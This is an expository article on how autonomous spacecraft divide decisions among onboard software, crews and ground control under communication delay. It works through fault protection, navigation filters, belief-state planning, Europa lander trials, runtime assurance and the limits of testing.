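# Autonomous spacecraft in unknown environments and the sharing of control with crews

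## Why spacecraft must decide for themselves, and who else can decide

An autonomous spacecraft can choose its own actions in pursuit of a goal without waiting for instructions from Earth. Most spacecraft can do this only in part. Engineers plan the work in advance, read the data that comes back and step in when something goes wrong. As recently as March 2025, *Exploration on autopilot* (Stahl, 2025) reported that every active mission relied on human control. Controlling a distant spacecraft this way is difficult because radio signals take time to cross space and the places it visits often differ from what its designers expected. When people are aboard, they can make decisions too, so someone has to settle beforehand which decisions belong to the crew, which to the onboard software, and which to ground control, the people on Earth who monitor and command the vehicle.

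### Delay and blackout

The one-way communication delay is the distance divided by the speed of light. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, gives a delay of 1.3 seconds for the Moon and 181.6 to 1,337.6 seconds for Mars, or roughly 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where Earth and Mars are in their orbits. Jupiter never comes closer to Earth than about 590 million kilometres, so its delay is at least 33 minutes. Sending a question and receiving the answer takes twice as long.

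Delays in NASA's network of deep-space antennas add to these figures. In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) therefore expect round trips of 5 to 14 seconds for crews on the lunar surface, compared with about 3 seconds during Apollo. For robots, controllers' work schedules often delay commands more than signal travel time does. According to *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025), controllers typically send commands to the Mars rovers once every one to three days.

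Spacecraft can also lose contact with Earth completely. Some of these blackouts are short and predictable. In *Artemis II Crew*, David (2026) describes how the crew, on a ten-day loop around the Moon in April 2026, watched meteoroids strike the far side during a planned loss of communications. The scientists in Houston heard about it afterwards. Longer blackouts occur about every 26 months, when Earth and Mars are on opposite sides of the Sun, an alignment called conjunction. Charged particles near the Sun then garble radio signals, even when the line of sight misses the solar disk. The length of the gap depends on the radio band. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd assumed that contact fails once Mars appears within 2 degrees of the Sun, and got an average gap of about 12 days for the conjunctions from 2034 to 2049. With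 a 3-degree limit, the average was nearly 20 days.

They also traced four possible crewed missions leaving Earth in 2039. Each had a blackout of about two to three weeks. It came while the crew was at Mars on the long-stay missions, and about two months into the trip home on the short-stay missions. A relay satellite placed well ahead of or behind Earth in its orbit could pass signals around the Sun and prevent the blackout, but the longer path would add about five minutes to the one-way delay. Robotic missions usually pause operations during conjunction, but a crew has to keep living and working.

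### When a decision belongs aboard

Suppose something goes wrong at a distance where the one-way delay is *d*. The first sign of trouble reaches Earth after *d*. People there need some time *h* to notice it, understand it and choose a response. If the antenna is busy or the Sun is in the way, they also wait a time *w* for the next contact. Their command then takes another *d* to arrive. If *T* is the time from the start of the trouble until the last moment at which a response still helps, ground control is too late whenever

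*T* < 2*d* + *h* + *w*.

In that case someone or something aboard has to decide. Flight controllers already estimate *T*; slides by Parisi list assessing "times-to-effect" among their routine tasks.

If a boulder comes into view when a lunar lander is 50 metres up and sinking at 5 metres per second, the lander has ten seconds before it touches down. A 5-second round trip for the signal and 5 seconds for a person on Earth to react would use up all ten before the lander began to sidestep. Steering from Earth would be harder still, because it takes many small corrections, each based on a picture already seconds old. The Apollo astronauts flew their landers themselves, and Parisi and colleagues treat a delay of about 3 seconds as the point where piloting passes to the crew.

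A Mars rover that starts to slip in sand may have only a few minutes before it buries its wheels. A signal takes between 6 and 45 minutes to travel to Earth and back, and the next command session may be a day off. But if the rover stops, it sinks little further, so *T* grows from minutes to weeks and engineers on Earth have time to plan how to drive it out. The software therefore needs the authority to stop the rover, but can leave the harder decision of how to free it to people. Much of the design of autonomous spacecraft consists of finding ways to divide decisions like this. Where none exists, designers can sometimes lengthen *T* by having the vehicle drive more slowly or carry larger reserves.

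If a slow leak in a crewed ship would take thirty hours to bring the cabin to a dangerous pressure, even the longest Mars delay leaves room for a day of analysis in Houston, unless the leak falls within a conjunction. But another event may require a decision sooner. On Artemis II, a warning of a suspected cabin leak came 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn, so the burn set the value of *T*. The astronaut Victor Glover later said that the same warning five minutes later could have changed everything (Dobrijevic, 2026, *Cabin leak suspected*). Fifteen minutes is enough time to talk to Earth from near the Moon, but from near Mars at its farthest, the crew's first message would still have been on its way when the burn was due.

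The formula also makes ground control look more capable than it is, because it allows for a single exchange and real emergencies take many. After the explosion on Apollo 13 in 1970, controllers believed that the command module had 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data. The data transfer normally took about 20 minutes, so controllers shortened the procedure as they went, reading out steps while the astronauts repeated them back and asked questions. With a 14-second round trip, forty such exchanges would have added more than nine minutes of waiting. Parisi and colleagues think that the rescue procedure might have broken down at lunar delays. They suggest that the crew would take over some urgent decisions at delays of one to five minutes, and all moment-to-moment decisions at around ten minutes. They call these thresholds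 notional, since no crew has ever flown with a delay much above 3 seconds.

### Automation and autonomy

A spacecraft that acts without the ground may be automated rather than autonomous. Frost (2011), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*, distinguishes the two by whether the system makes choices. An automated system follows a script, possibly a very elaborate one, in which the designers have already made every decision, and it stops and requests help if it meets a situation outside the script. An autonomous system keeps pursuing its objective when events depart from the plan, as the Deep Space 1 probe did for 29 hours in an early flight experiment. Most machines combine the two. Frost's example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which works out the shape of a room but cannot free its own brushes.

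NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) similarly defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals "while operating independently of external control". It adds that autonomy is not the same as artificial intelligence, though it may use it, and that an autonomous system may include people. A ship whose crew can run it without Earth is autonomous in this sense even if its software is simple. NASA uses that meaning in its rules for human rating, the certification that a spacecraft is safe enough to carry people and that its crew can operate it. One rule requires "autonomous operation" of every function whose loss would be catastrophic, which NASA explains is because keeping the crew alive must not depend on communication with Earth. The rule allows either an astronaut or a computer to perform the function. A good part of the literature also uses "autonomous" for systems that include people.

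### Three kinds of ignorance

To apply the rule about *T*, somebody has to know roughly what *T* is, which requires knowing what is happening. Spacecraft designers can be ignorant in three different ways.

Sometimes engineers know which quantity matters but not its value. For example, they can't know in advance the exact density of the Martian air on the day of a landing. They can estimate a range, simulate the landing many times across it, and carry enough spare fuel for the worst conditions in that range. Sensors may narrow the range during the descent.

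Sometimes engineers can name a possible danger but have no good idea how likely it is. A smooth plain might be a thin crust over loose sand, and if nobody has driven there, they have no record from which to estimate the odds. They can still write a response and test it. But they cannot confidently say how much weight, money or caution the danger deserves, because that calculation needs a probability and they can only guess at it.

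Sometimes a spacecraft meets a condition that nobody anticipated, so engineers had no range of conditions to simulate and no response to test. Worse, the software may mistake the new condition for one it has a response to, and promptly carry out the wrong response. Monitoring for departures from normal behaviour, instead of for particular faults, gives some protection. NASA's taxonomy calls this anomaly detection, and one of its examples is a rover sinking too far into loose sand. Such a detector can establish that something is wrong without a description of the problem, but it cannot determine how to fix it.

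Unlisted conditions may be common. In other slides on crewed flight, Parisi counts 68 high-priority incidents and classes 33 of them, nearly half, as unanticipated, urgent and of unknown origin. That share is better read as an upper limit, because a fault that surprises everyone when it happens can turn out to be of a familiar type. The broader term *unmodelled condition* covers both unlisted conditions and those that the designers modelled incorrectly.

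### The three holders of authority

Authority here means the power to make a given decision and have the vehicle act on it. Ground control has held most of this authority for most of the history of crewed flight because, as Frank and colleagues explain, a large team on Earth allowed for a smaller crew, a simpler and lighter vehicle, and a cheaper mission. More than 80 specialists watch over a crewed flight at any moment. They have the design records and manufacturing data, and they can rest between shifts. But signals take time to reach Earth, so the specialists see the vehicle as it was when it sent the data.

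The crew can see events as they happen, and people can improvise. But a Mars crew would have perhaps four to six members, with other work to do. Software reacts faster than the crew or ground controllers and does not tire, but it is limited to what its designers put in and what it can infer from its sensors. Authority can pass between the crew, ground controllers and software from one decision to the next. Engineers grade the possible divisions of control between people and machines on scales called levels of automation.

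A 2013 incident on the International Space Station shows how much work a fault can create. Software shut down a pump in one of the station's two cooling loops when the coolant got too cold, the kind of quick, protective decision that suits software. Controllers on the ground then restarted the loop, chose which equipment to switch off, and tested a suspect valve by hand, while the astronauts carried on with their normal day. The investigation ran around the clock for 12 days and ended with a spacewalk to replace the pump module. Parisi and colleagues worked through the first two hours again on paper, this time with a crew of four on the way to Mars and a 20-minute one-way communication delay. Two astronauts would have had to run the restart procedure while the other two sorted through about 30 alarms and decided what to shut down. Controllers on the ground would still have done the planning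 and analysis, but they would not have dared to send commands without knowing the ship's current state.

As spacecraft software becomes more capable, ground controllers' work changes but does not disappear. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, by Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, describes an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton in which controllers send goals ranked by priority instead of timed commands. If the software detected a plume on Triton during a mapping run, it would rearrange the run to photograph the plume. Controllers would then have to reconstruct what the software had decided and why, and look for faults that its adjustments might have hidden.

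### Fault protection and safe mode

The oldest and most widespread form of onboard authority is fault protection, software that detects failures and responds to them without waiting for the ground. It compares measurements such as voltage or temperature with set limits. When a reading stays out of bounds, it starts a response that engineers wrote beforehand, with milder steps before severe ones. *Fault Protection* (1995), a Jet Propulsion Laboratory guideline drawn from probes such as Voyager and Galileo, allows a response on board only if the ground cannot practicably provide it or if the fault needs action within two weeks. This is the same rule about *T*, in the case where the waiting time *w* is the largest part. NASA's software engineering handbook links the typical figure of 14 days to the interval between contacts with the ground.

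The general-purpose response to a fault is safe mode. The spacecraft stops its scheduled activities, switches off everything inessential, turns to an orientation that provides power and a tolerable temperature, and listens for commands from Earth. It does not resume its earlier work until told to. Safe mode requires no diagnosis, so it can work even against a fault that nobody listed in advance. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory guideline otherwise requires little protection against unlisted faults. It allows engineers to assume one fault at a time and usually does not require them to guard against errors in the design itself.

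All this works in cruise because a coasting spacecraft has nothing to run into. Gravity fixes its path, its batteries are charging, and it can wait a fortnight and lose only time. A lander a kilometre above the ground has no equivalent safe state, because it will fall if it drops its activities. For such critical events, the laboratory therefore reverses the priorities, so that the software puts finishing the event ahead of the spacecraft's safety. Engineers may even disable some fault responses during the event so that a false alarm cannot interrupt it. For the Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover, they also wrote a second landing program that followed the primary one step by step, ready to take control if the main computer or its software failed. This backup gives good protection against a computer crash, but none against a wrong assumption about the ground if both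 programs rely on it.

Safe mode can itself fail because of a design mistake. The board that investigated the loss of NASA's Lewis satellite blamed a technically flawed safe mode, which controllers had trusted without proof and failed to watch. Engineers realised only after Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter launched that a solar flare could corrupt all the identical backup copies of its files at once, including files it might need to enter safe mode. Safe mode also only partly suits a crewed ship, since the people inside need air, heat and water however many systems the software turns off.

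### The kinds of evidence

Design analysis can show that software behaves well if its model of the world is right, but in an unknown environment the model may be wrong. Flight tests are more convincing, but they are few and often short, and the testers choose many of the faults. Missions to unmapped surfaces have met real surprises, but each involved a different body and a different vehicle, so it is hard to generalize from them. Accident investigators explain single failures in depth and with hindsight, but they seldom examine the flights on which the same assumption held. Simulators and practice habitats allow proper comparisons but are less realistic, and they may understate the harm that delay does in complex or dangerous tasks. Crewed flights involve real danger, but none has gone far beyond the Moon. The remaining evidence for missions that nobody has flown comes from audits and from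 experts, who have no record of such flights to check their judgements against.

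## Design analysis: how software can act when its model is wrong

Flight software contains a model of the spacecraft and its surroundings, which engineers write before launch as equations, tables and probabilities. The software uses this model to predict what the sensors should read and what each action will do. When a prediction fails, the cause may be a faulty sensor, a broken part or a mistake in the model itself, and the right response to one of these can be disastrous if the cause is another. Engineers can use mathematics to establish how well a method copes with this ambiguity if its assumptions hold, and a worked example to show what happens when a particular assumption fails. They can't use either to establish how often the assumptions will fail on a world that nobody has visited.

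### Rejecting a reading that is true

Navigation software commonly estimates position with some version of the Kalman filter, an algorithm dating from 1960. The filter takes the last estimate of the spacecraft's position and speed, adds the motion measured since, and predicts what each sensor should now read. Call the predicted reading *p* and the actual reading *z*. Engineers call the difference, *z* − *p*, the innovation. If the prediction has a typical error (standard deviation) of σ₁ and the sensor has a typical error of σ₂, and the two errors are independent, the innovation should have a variance of

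*S* = σ₁² + σ₂².

The filter then moves its estimate toward the reading by a fraction σ₁²/*S* of the innovation.

Take a lander whose predicted altitude is uncertain by 100 m and whose altimeter is uncertain by 10 m. Then *S* is 10,100 and its square root is about 100.5 m, so the innovation should usually be no more than 100 m or so. Because the altimeter is much more precise than the prediction, the filter moves its estimate 99% of the way to each reading. That is a good policy for honest readings and a terrible one for a stray reflection, since a single false value could shift the estimate by kilometres. Engineers therefore add a test that discards any reading for which

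|*z* − *p*| > 3√*S*.

In this case the limit is about 300 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this "three-sigma" test throws away only about one good reading in 370.

Suppose the lander now crosses the rim of a crater whose floor is 3,000 m below. The altimeter correctly shows that the ground is 3,000 m further away. The innovation is 30 times its expected size, which should practically never happen, so the software discards this reading and the ones that follow. Its altitude estimate is now 3,000 m too low, and the lander slows for touchdown far above the ground, where it can burn the rest of its fuel. The Japanese lander HAKUTO-R was lost in 2023 after its software rejected true altitude readings in much this way.

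The arithmetic in the test is correct, but *S* allows only for errors in the lander's motion and in the altimeter, and treats the shape of the ground as known. If engineers added a terrain uncertainty of 1,000 m, the limit would rise to about 3,015 m and the true reading would just pass. But so would almost any false reading up to 3,000 m off, which the test was meant to reject. A filter may also recover by itself, because its predictions become less certain the longer it goes without accepting a reading. However, if the uncertainty grows by 5 m every second, it takes three minutes to reach the 1,000 m at which the filter would accept a 3,000 m jump, and a descending lander may not have that long.

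A better approach is to compare explanations. The three-sigma test measures only how badly a reading fits the assumption that everything is normal. It takes no account of whether a sensor fault fits any better. Suppose engineers judge that the altimeter gives a false reading once in 1,000 times, and that false readings can fall anywhere in a range of 10,000 m. They also judge that the chance of crossing a cliff at any given reading is one in 10,000, and that the drop could be anything up to 5,000 m. Bayes' rule multiplies how probable each explanation was beforehand by how probable it makes the reading:

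cliff : fault = (1/10,000 × 1/5,000) : (1/1,000 × 1/10,000) = 1 : 5.

After one reading, a fault is therefore five times as likely as a cliff, and the software can reasonably ignore the jump. But the next reading, a fraction of a second later, also shows a drop of 3,000 m. The chance that a second random glitch would occur and give a value within about 40 m of the first is one in 125,000. A cliff would produce the same reading almost every time. The odds are now about 25,000 to 1 in favour of the cliff, so the software should accept the altimeter's value.

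Some faults persist, however. If one fault in a hundred leaves the altimeter with a constant offset, a cliff is only about 20 times as likely as an offset. More matching readings will not raise that ratio, because either one would produce them. A second instrument or a map could settle the matter. If images from orbit show a crater rim near the predicted position, engineers might put the chance of a cliff there at one in ten. The odds would then favour the cliff by 200 to 1 on the first reading.

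The software should also weigh the consequences of each mistake. Rejecting a true drop wastes fuel at high altitude, while accepting a false one makes the lander brake too late and hit the ground. Either mistake loses the lander, so the software should act on the more likely explanation, unless the lander is high enough to wait a second for more readings. The probabilities in this example are guesses, as they would be for any unexplored surface, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If cliffs were ten times rarer, the odds after the second reading would still be 2,500 to 1 in favour of a cliff. However, the method only works if somebody has included "the ground dropped away" in the list of explanations.

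### Planning with a belief state

The same reasoning can guide what a spacecraft does next. Its software keeps a belief state, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world, and revises them after every action and observation. Engineers usually set this up as a partially observable Markov decision process. This mathematical framework specifies the possible states, the available actions, the observations the sensors might return, the chance that each action changes one state into another, and a reward for each outcome. If *b*(*s*) is the current probability of state *s*, and the spacecraft takes action *a* and observes *o*, the new probability of state *s*′ is

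*b*′(*s*′) = *k* · *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) · Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*),

where the sum runs over all the states *s*. *T* is the chance that the action leads from *s* to *s*′, *O* is the chance of the observation if *s*′ is true, and *k* scales the results so that they add up to one.

For example, a lander on an icy moon might have to decide where to drill. The ice in front of it is equally likely to be soft or hard. A sample from soft ice is worth 10 points, while a failed attempt on hard ice loses 6 points for the energy it uses up. A less interesting patch nearby is certain to yield a sample worth 3. Drilling at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2, so the nearby patch looks better. But the lander can first press on the ice with its arm, which uses up 1 point and identifies the ice correctly 80% of the time. If the result is "soft", the probability of soft ice rises to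 0.8 and drilling is worth 6.8. If the result is "hard", the lander goes to the nearby patch for 3. Pressing first is therefore worth 0.5 × 6.8 + 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 3.9. The planner chooses to press first, even though pressing collects no sample, because the information adds more to the expected score than the 1 point deducted.

If the ice differs from the samples that engineers tested on Earth, the arm might identify it correctly only 60% of the time. The plan's actual value is then 2.3, less than that of going straight to the dull patch, but the software will keep choosing it. Omitting a possible state is worse. If the ice is a thin crust over a cavity and nobody included that possibility, its probability starts at zero and stays there whatever the sensors report, because the update rule works by multiplication. Engineers can add a state called "something else", but they still have to specify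 what readings it would produce.

*Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning* (Kim, Warner and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to a proposed mission to Enceladus, a moon of Saturn that sprays ice from an underground ocean into space. The spacecraft would catch the ice in a funnel and look for traces of life with six instruments. The model's state consists of the amount of material in the funnel and whether it contains anything biological. At each step, the software can run an instrument, collect more material, or declare that the sample does or does not contain life. A network of conditional probabilities links life to ten measurements, such as the presence of cell membranes or the variety of amino acids. These probabilities come from published work and expert judgement, because nobody has biological data from an icy moon.

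Kim and colleagues calculated the whole plan in advance as a lookup table that gives the best action for every combination of belief and sample volume. Engineers could inspect and test such a table before launch, and a slow onboard computer could still use it. They compared this approach with the mission's existing plan, which fills the sample chamber, runs every instrument, and declares a result if the probability of life has crossed a threshold. They simulated each plan in 10,000 runs of 200 steps. The best lookup table classified about 68% of samples correctly, against 28% for the existing plan, so the "nearly 40%" reduction in errors they report is in percentage points.

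Random guessing would get half the samples right, so a score of 28% probably means that the existing plan often ran out of time before reaching a conclusion. One instrument, a nanopore sequencer, uses 89% of a full chamber, and material arrives at about 3% of a chamber per step, so the plan waits more than 30 steps before it measures anything. Part of the gain therefore comes from not waiting. When material arrived about three times as fast, the existing plan missed life in 42.1% of the cases where it was present, while the best table missed it in 12.9%.

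That faster rate was the only real departure from expected conditions in the study, since the case it labels "slow" used the same rate as the main experiments. The simulated samples also came from a smoother version of the same probability network that the software used to interpret them. The results therefore show how much belief-state planning can gain when its model of Enceladus is about right, but not how quickly that gain disappears when the model is wrong. The software's verdicts are also not reliable enough to use alone. If one sample in a hundred contained life, a system that is right 68% of the time would raise so many false alarms that only about 2% of its reports of life would be true.

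Inspecting the table showed that the most accurate version often declared a result after using only a few instruments, even with plenty of material left. A more cautious version gathered evidence the way scientists would want but got about 59% of samples wrong. Kim and colleagues thought the cautious version better reflected how operators reason. Either the scientists' intuition is mistaken or the reward formula omits something they care about, and it would be important to find out which before launching an actual mission.

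### Trials for a Europa lander

Engineers have brought planning under uncertainty closest to working hardware for a possible lander on Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter. The lander would run for about 30 days on a battery it could not recharge. Because of Europa's orbit, it would be out of contact with Earth for about 42 of every 84 hours. Waiting for instructions would use up energy, and nobody knows how hard the ice is to dig. Joseph Bowkett, who led the field study, told The Debrief that NASA has not funded the concept as a mission.

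In *A Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution*, Russino, Wang and colleagues (2024) decided against Markov decision processes because they require too much computation and handle simultaneous activities poorly. Computing power is limited on spacecraft. The Perseverance rover's processor carries out 200 to 300 million instructions per second, less than a thousandth of the speed of an ordinary desktop chip from 2016. Their planner, MEXEC, treats a lander's mission as a set of task chains, such as excavating a site, collecting a sample, analysing it and sending the results home. Each chain needs a certain amount of energy and has a utility, a number for its scientific worth. The planner builds a schedule by adding chains, favouring those with the most utility per unit of energy, and rejects any schedule that would exceed the battery's charge. Most of the utility counts only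 when the data reach Earth, so collecting a sample adds little if the lander lacks the energy to send the results.

The researchers compared four ways of dealing with failures. A static plan stops at the first failure. A second strategy halts and waits for people on Earth to fix the problem. A third, flexible execution, retries the failed task or lets it run late, and asks Earth for help only if that doesn't work. The most autonomous strategy adds replanning, in which the software writes a new schedule from the lander's current state. The researchers assumed that each task fails with a probability of 0.1, that flexible execution can fix 30% of failures, that replanning can fix 60% of the remainder, and that people on Earth can fix everything else. With those figures, a static plan completes nine tasks on average before it stops. A 20-task plan that sends every failure to Earth needs help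 twice on average. Flexible execution reduces that to 1.4 times, and adding replanning reduces it to about 0.6.

In simulations with 50 runs per case, the strategies ranked in the expected order, and replanning earned the most utility. When tasks used 10% more energy than predicted, the planner switched to tasks that needed little energy, such as recording ground tremors. When tasks used 10% less, it often fitted in another sample. These are errors in the value of a quantity the model already contains, and the planner can correct them as it goes. According to JPL, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the software can raise its estimate of the energy needed for sampling once it finds the ice harder than expected. The simulations did not include a failure that nobody could fix or one that the software did not notice, although Russino and colleagues list "succeeds erroneously" among the dangers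 on Europa.

*Demonstrating Autonomy for Complex Space Missions* (Wagner, Mauceri and colleagues, 2023) reports a fuller simulation of the lander in 12 scenarios, including failed batteries, colder surroundings and a sudden drop in the data transmission rate. The engineers tried both MEXEC and TRACE, a simpler program that follows a prepared flow of activities and reacts to events without predicting ahead. TRACE sometimes started an activity that produced a lot of data just before the final transmission phase, leaving too little energy to send it. MEXEC once began that phase too early but, with energy left after sending everything, went back to collecting data, which nobody had explicitly programmed it to do. But the engineers often couldn't work out why MEXEC had chosen an action, or predict how changing a utility would alter the mission.

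In two of the scenarios, people on Earth changed the plan, and the lander collected fewer samples while it waited for them. Wagner and colleagues conclude that ground controllers should rarely override the software. The scenarios were adequate for measuring the effect of waiting, but they gave the people on Earth little of value to contribute. In one, the new instructions were to take a single sample from each site regardless of its scientific value. A fair test of human intervention would need a case where the software had misunderstood its surroundings and somebody in mission control could see the mistake.

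In August 2022, a prototype lander with a drill and scoop was tested on the Matanuska Glacier in Alaska. It chose sites from its own images, dug 10 cm down and collected 100 g of ice, and the team ran 58 sampling tests. Wagner and colleagues report that TRACE commanded the lander in these tests, so the evidence for the utility-driven planner comes only from simulation. The glacier provided real, irregular ice, which simulations reproduce poorly. It could not reproduce Europa's surface temperature of around 100 kelvin, its vacuum or its low gravity, all of which may change how ice breaks.

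### Fault protection built from a system model

A planner needs information about which parts of the spacecraft still work. JPL describes traditional fault protection, which uses fixed limits and prepared responses, as inflexible toward unanticipated faults. JPL says this approach is designed to make the spacecraft "fail-safe", whereas an autonomous mission needs it to be "fail-operational", meaning able to recover and carry on. Model-based fault management replaces the list of limits with a description of how healthy components behave and affect one another.

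Many spacecraft turn by spinning a heavy wheel in the opposite direction. If the software commands a wheel to speed up but the wheel's speed sensor reads zero, a limit check might switch the wheel off. A model connects the command and the wheel's speed to the spacecraft's rotation, which a gyroscope measures separately. If the gyroscope shows the spacecraft turning at the predicted rate, the wheel must be spinning and its speed sensor must have failed. The software can work this out by removing each component from the model in turn and checking whether the remaining readings agree. It doesn't need a list of faults, so it can locate a broken component even if nobody foresaw how it would break.

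The software can still attribute a problem outside its model to the wrong component. If a gas leak starts to turn the spacecraft while the wheels are still, the gyroscope's reading contradicts the model. Removing the gyroscope from the model resolves the contradiction, so the software wrongly concludes that the gyroscope has failed. A second gyroscope with matching readings would rule this out. The software would then have a contradiction it couldn't explain, which is more useful than a false explanation because it gives a reason for caution. In a 2025 simulation, JPL connected a diagnosis program of this kind to a control system with spare sensors and actuators. After a fault, another program checked whether enough healthy components remained to keep control and, if so, let the system continue in a reduced form.

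Engineers can also use such models long before launch. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions*, from August 2026, describes work on HelioSwarm, a planned group of nine satellites that will study turbulence in the solar wind. Separate specialists often add fault management after the normal system has been designed, using separate models. For HelioSwarm, the company Qualtech Systems wrote a single design model and translated it into a model of failures. Its software then listed the ways each part could fail and the effects of each failure. It also produced fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a serious failure back to the combinations of smaller ones that could cause it. The software used these results to recommend changes such as better positions for sensors.

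This demonstration used an early design and did not test any software in flight. The analysis should help engineers find gaps while they are still cheap to fix, but because software generates it from a design model, it will omit whatever the model omits. Suppose two backup computers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If the model treats them as independent, the fault tree gives a one-in-a-million chance of losing both. If a solar flare has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disabling both at once, the true risk is about a hundred times higher. The backup files on Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter had a similar shared weakness.

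### Unfamiliar inputs and simpler controllers

Neural networks are especially difficult because nobody writes down their model of the world. A network learns to recognise rocks or slopes from training images, but it gives an answer for any image, even one unlike those it trained on. Engineers therefore add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. A common type records the numbers the network computes internally for each training image, finds their average and spread, and measures how far a new image's numbers are from that average, relative to the spread. This resembles the altimeter test, but with hundreds of numbers instead of one.

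Setting the threshold involves a similar compromise. If a detector accepts 99% of familiar images and a camera takes ten a second, it will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds, so the software should wait for several alarms in a row. Missed cases are harder to prevent. A network that learned to find rocks by their shadows may represent dark, shadowless ice in the same way as smooth sand, so the distance would be small and the detector would raise no alarm. Another type of detector compares several separately trained networks and raises an alarm when they disagree, but networks that learned from the same images can make the same mistake. On a new world, a detector may instead raise too many false alarms, because most of what the camera sees will be unfamiliar and most of it harmless.

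The spacecraft also needs a way to respond when an alarm sounds. Runtime assurance pairs a complex controller, which may contain neural networks, with a much simpler one that engineers have thoroughly verified. A monitor leaves the complex controller in charge while the simple one could still rescue the vehicle, and switches to the simple one before a rescue becomes impossible. Engineers then do not have to prove that the complex controller is safe, provided that the monitor and the simple controller are sound.

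The switching point follows from the physics. A lander descending at speed *v*, whose simple controller can slow it at a rate *a* after a delay *t*, has to switch while its height *h* is still greater than

*v*²/2*a* + *vt* + *m*,

where *m* is a margin for error in the height. At 30 metres per second, with braking of 3 metres per second squared, it needs 150 m to stop. A half-second delay adds 15 m and a 30 m margin brings the total to 195 m. The monitor does not have to understand why the complex controller is behaving badly, or even recognise that it is. It only has to compare the height with this figure.

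That makes runtime assurance effective against mistakes in the complex controller. It offers less protection against mistakes about the world, because the monitor and the simple controller also use a model. If the engine turned out to slow the lander at only 2 metres per second squared, a lander that switched controllers at exactly 195 m would hit the ground at about 13 metres per second. If the altitude estimate were 3,000 m too low because the software had rejected the altimeter's readings, the simple controller would stop the lander 3,000 m above the ground. The approach works best where a safe fallback requires little information, as it does for a rover that can stop. Braking is a less complete fallback for a lander, which also has to find a flat place to land.

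### What tests and proofs leave out

Before launch, engineers check that the software will work partly by testing it, usually in simulation, but there are far too many possible cases to cover. Twenty conditions with five possible values each give about 95 trillion combinations, which would take some 3,000 years to run at a thousand simulations per second. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) notes that fault responses and rover navigation on earlier missions were already too varied to test completely. Teams tested representative and extreme cases instead.

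With random sampling, engineers do not have to test every combination of conditions. If a thousand independent, randomly sampled simulated landings all succeed, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But this applies only to conditions like the ones they simulated. If the simulator has no cliffs, more landings will provide no evidence about cliffs. Adaptive stress testing uses software to search for the combinations most likely to cause a failure. It is much better than random sampling at finding rare failures, but it too can search only among conditions that the simulator contains.

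A mathematical proof can cover every case in a model. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes a method that works on a Markov decision process, which is the same as the planning framework above except that the system always knows its current state. Software can calculate, for example, a robot's highest possible probability of reaching its goal without entering a hazard, and find the plan that achieves that probability.

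Suppose a rover can take either of two routes. The short one crosses two sandy stretches, each with a 2% chance of trapping it, so the rover has a 96% chance (0.98²) of getting through. The long one crosses five firmer stretches, each with a 0.5% chance of trapping it, which gives a 97.5% chance. A model checker using these figures will prove that the long route is safer. But if each firmer stretch is really a thin crust with a 5% chance of giving way, the rover has only a 77% chance of getting through on that route. The proof is still correct for the ground the engineers described, but the real ground is different.

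Engineers can give the software ranges instead of single figures and ask for the plan with the best worst case. If the chance of getting stuck is 2% to 4% on each stretch of the short route and 0.5% to 5% on each stretch of the long one, the short route has the better worst case, a 92% chance of getting through. This method accounts for uncertain values but favors cautious plans. It cannot help with a hazard that the model leaves out, and wide ranges can make every plan look unacceptable.

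### Missions that keep changing after launch

If nobody can list every condition beforehand, perhaps the design should stay open until the spacecraft has seen where it is. *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, which came out of a workshop at the California Institute of Technology, proposes this approach. NASA explored Mars with 22 missions over several decades, and each could build on earlier findings. Reaching Saturn's moons takes about ten years, so Ono and colleagues estimate that exploring them the same way would take centuries. They want one or a few highly adaptable missions to do the work of a whole series. A spacecraft would start with safe, simple tasks such as taking pictures from orbit, learn what the surface is like, and then change its own behaviour for harder tasks such as drilling.

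To make this possible, they would build as many functions as they could in software. For example, a panel of small, separately controlled antennas can change its beam on command, unlike a dish, which has a fixed beam. The spacecraft would also carry more sensors, fuel, computing power and connections between its parts than its first tasks required. Past rescues support the idea. When the main antenna of the Galileo probe failed to open on the way to Jupiter, engineers sent new software that compressed its data so that a weaker antenna could transmit it. Deep Space 1 used a science camera to find its bearings from the stars. Ono and colleagues think that a programmable radio on Cassini could have fixed a communication fault with the Huygens probe that engineers found only after launch.

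In nearly all these cases, however, people on Earth diagnosed the problem, wrote the new software and tested it before sending it. The cases are therefore good evidence for building adaptable hardware, but much weaker evidence that a spacecraft could make such changes alone. Ono and colleagues expect some revision on board, and suggest that a spacecraft might update its scientific plan and eventually work like an independent researcher. They discuss reprogramming mostly as something operators do, so it is less clear how far the spacecraft would rewrite its own flight code.

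Ono and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that engineers cannot easily verify a system that will change after testing. Verification normally means checking that a system meets its requirements, but some requirements would not exist until the spacecraft arrived. Each change could also affect other parts unexpectedly, and earlier test results might no longer apply. Ono and colleagues propose judging whether the system can adapt, as examiners judge pilots, who qualify by performing acceptably in a range of situations without facing every possible one. They assume that a spacecraft that adapts well to a rich enough set of scenarios will probably adapt to related ones that nobody foresaw.

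That assumption is reasonable but untested, and the comparison with pilots makes it seem stronger than it is. Examiners know from a long record of flights how pilots who pass a test later perform, and a trainee brings years of ordinary experience with weather, machines and falling objects. No such record exists for adaptive spacecraft. A strange world is also likely to produce surprises unrelated to the practice scenarios, and the proposal most needs to handle those.

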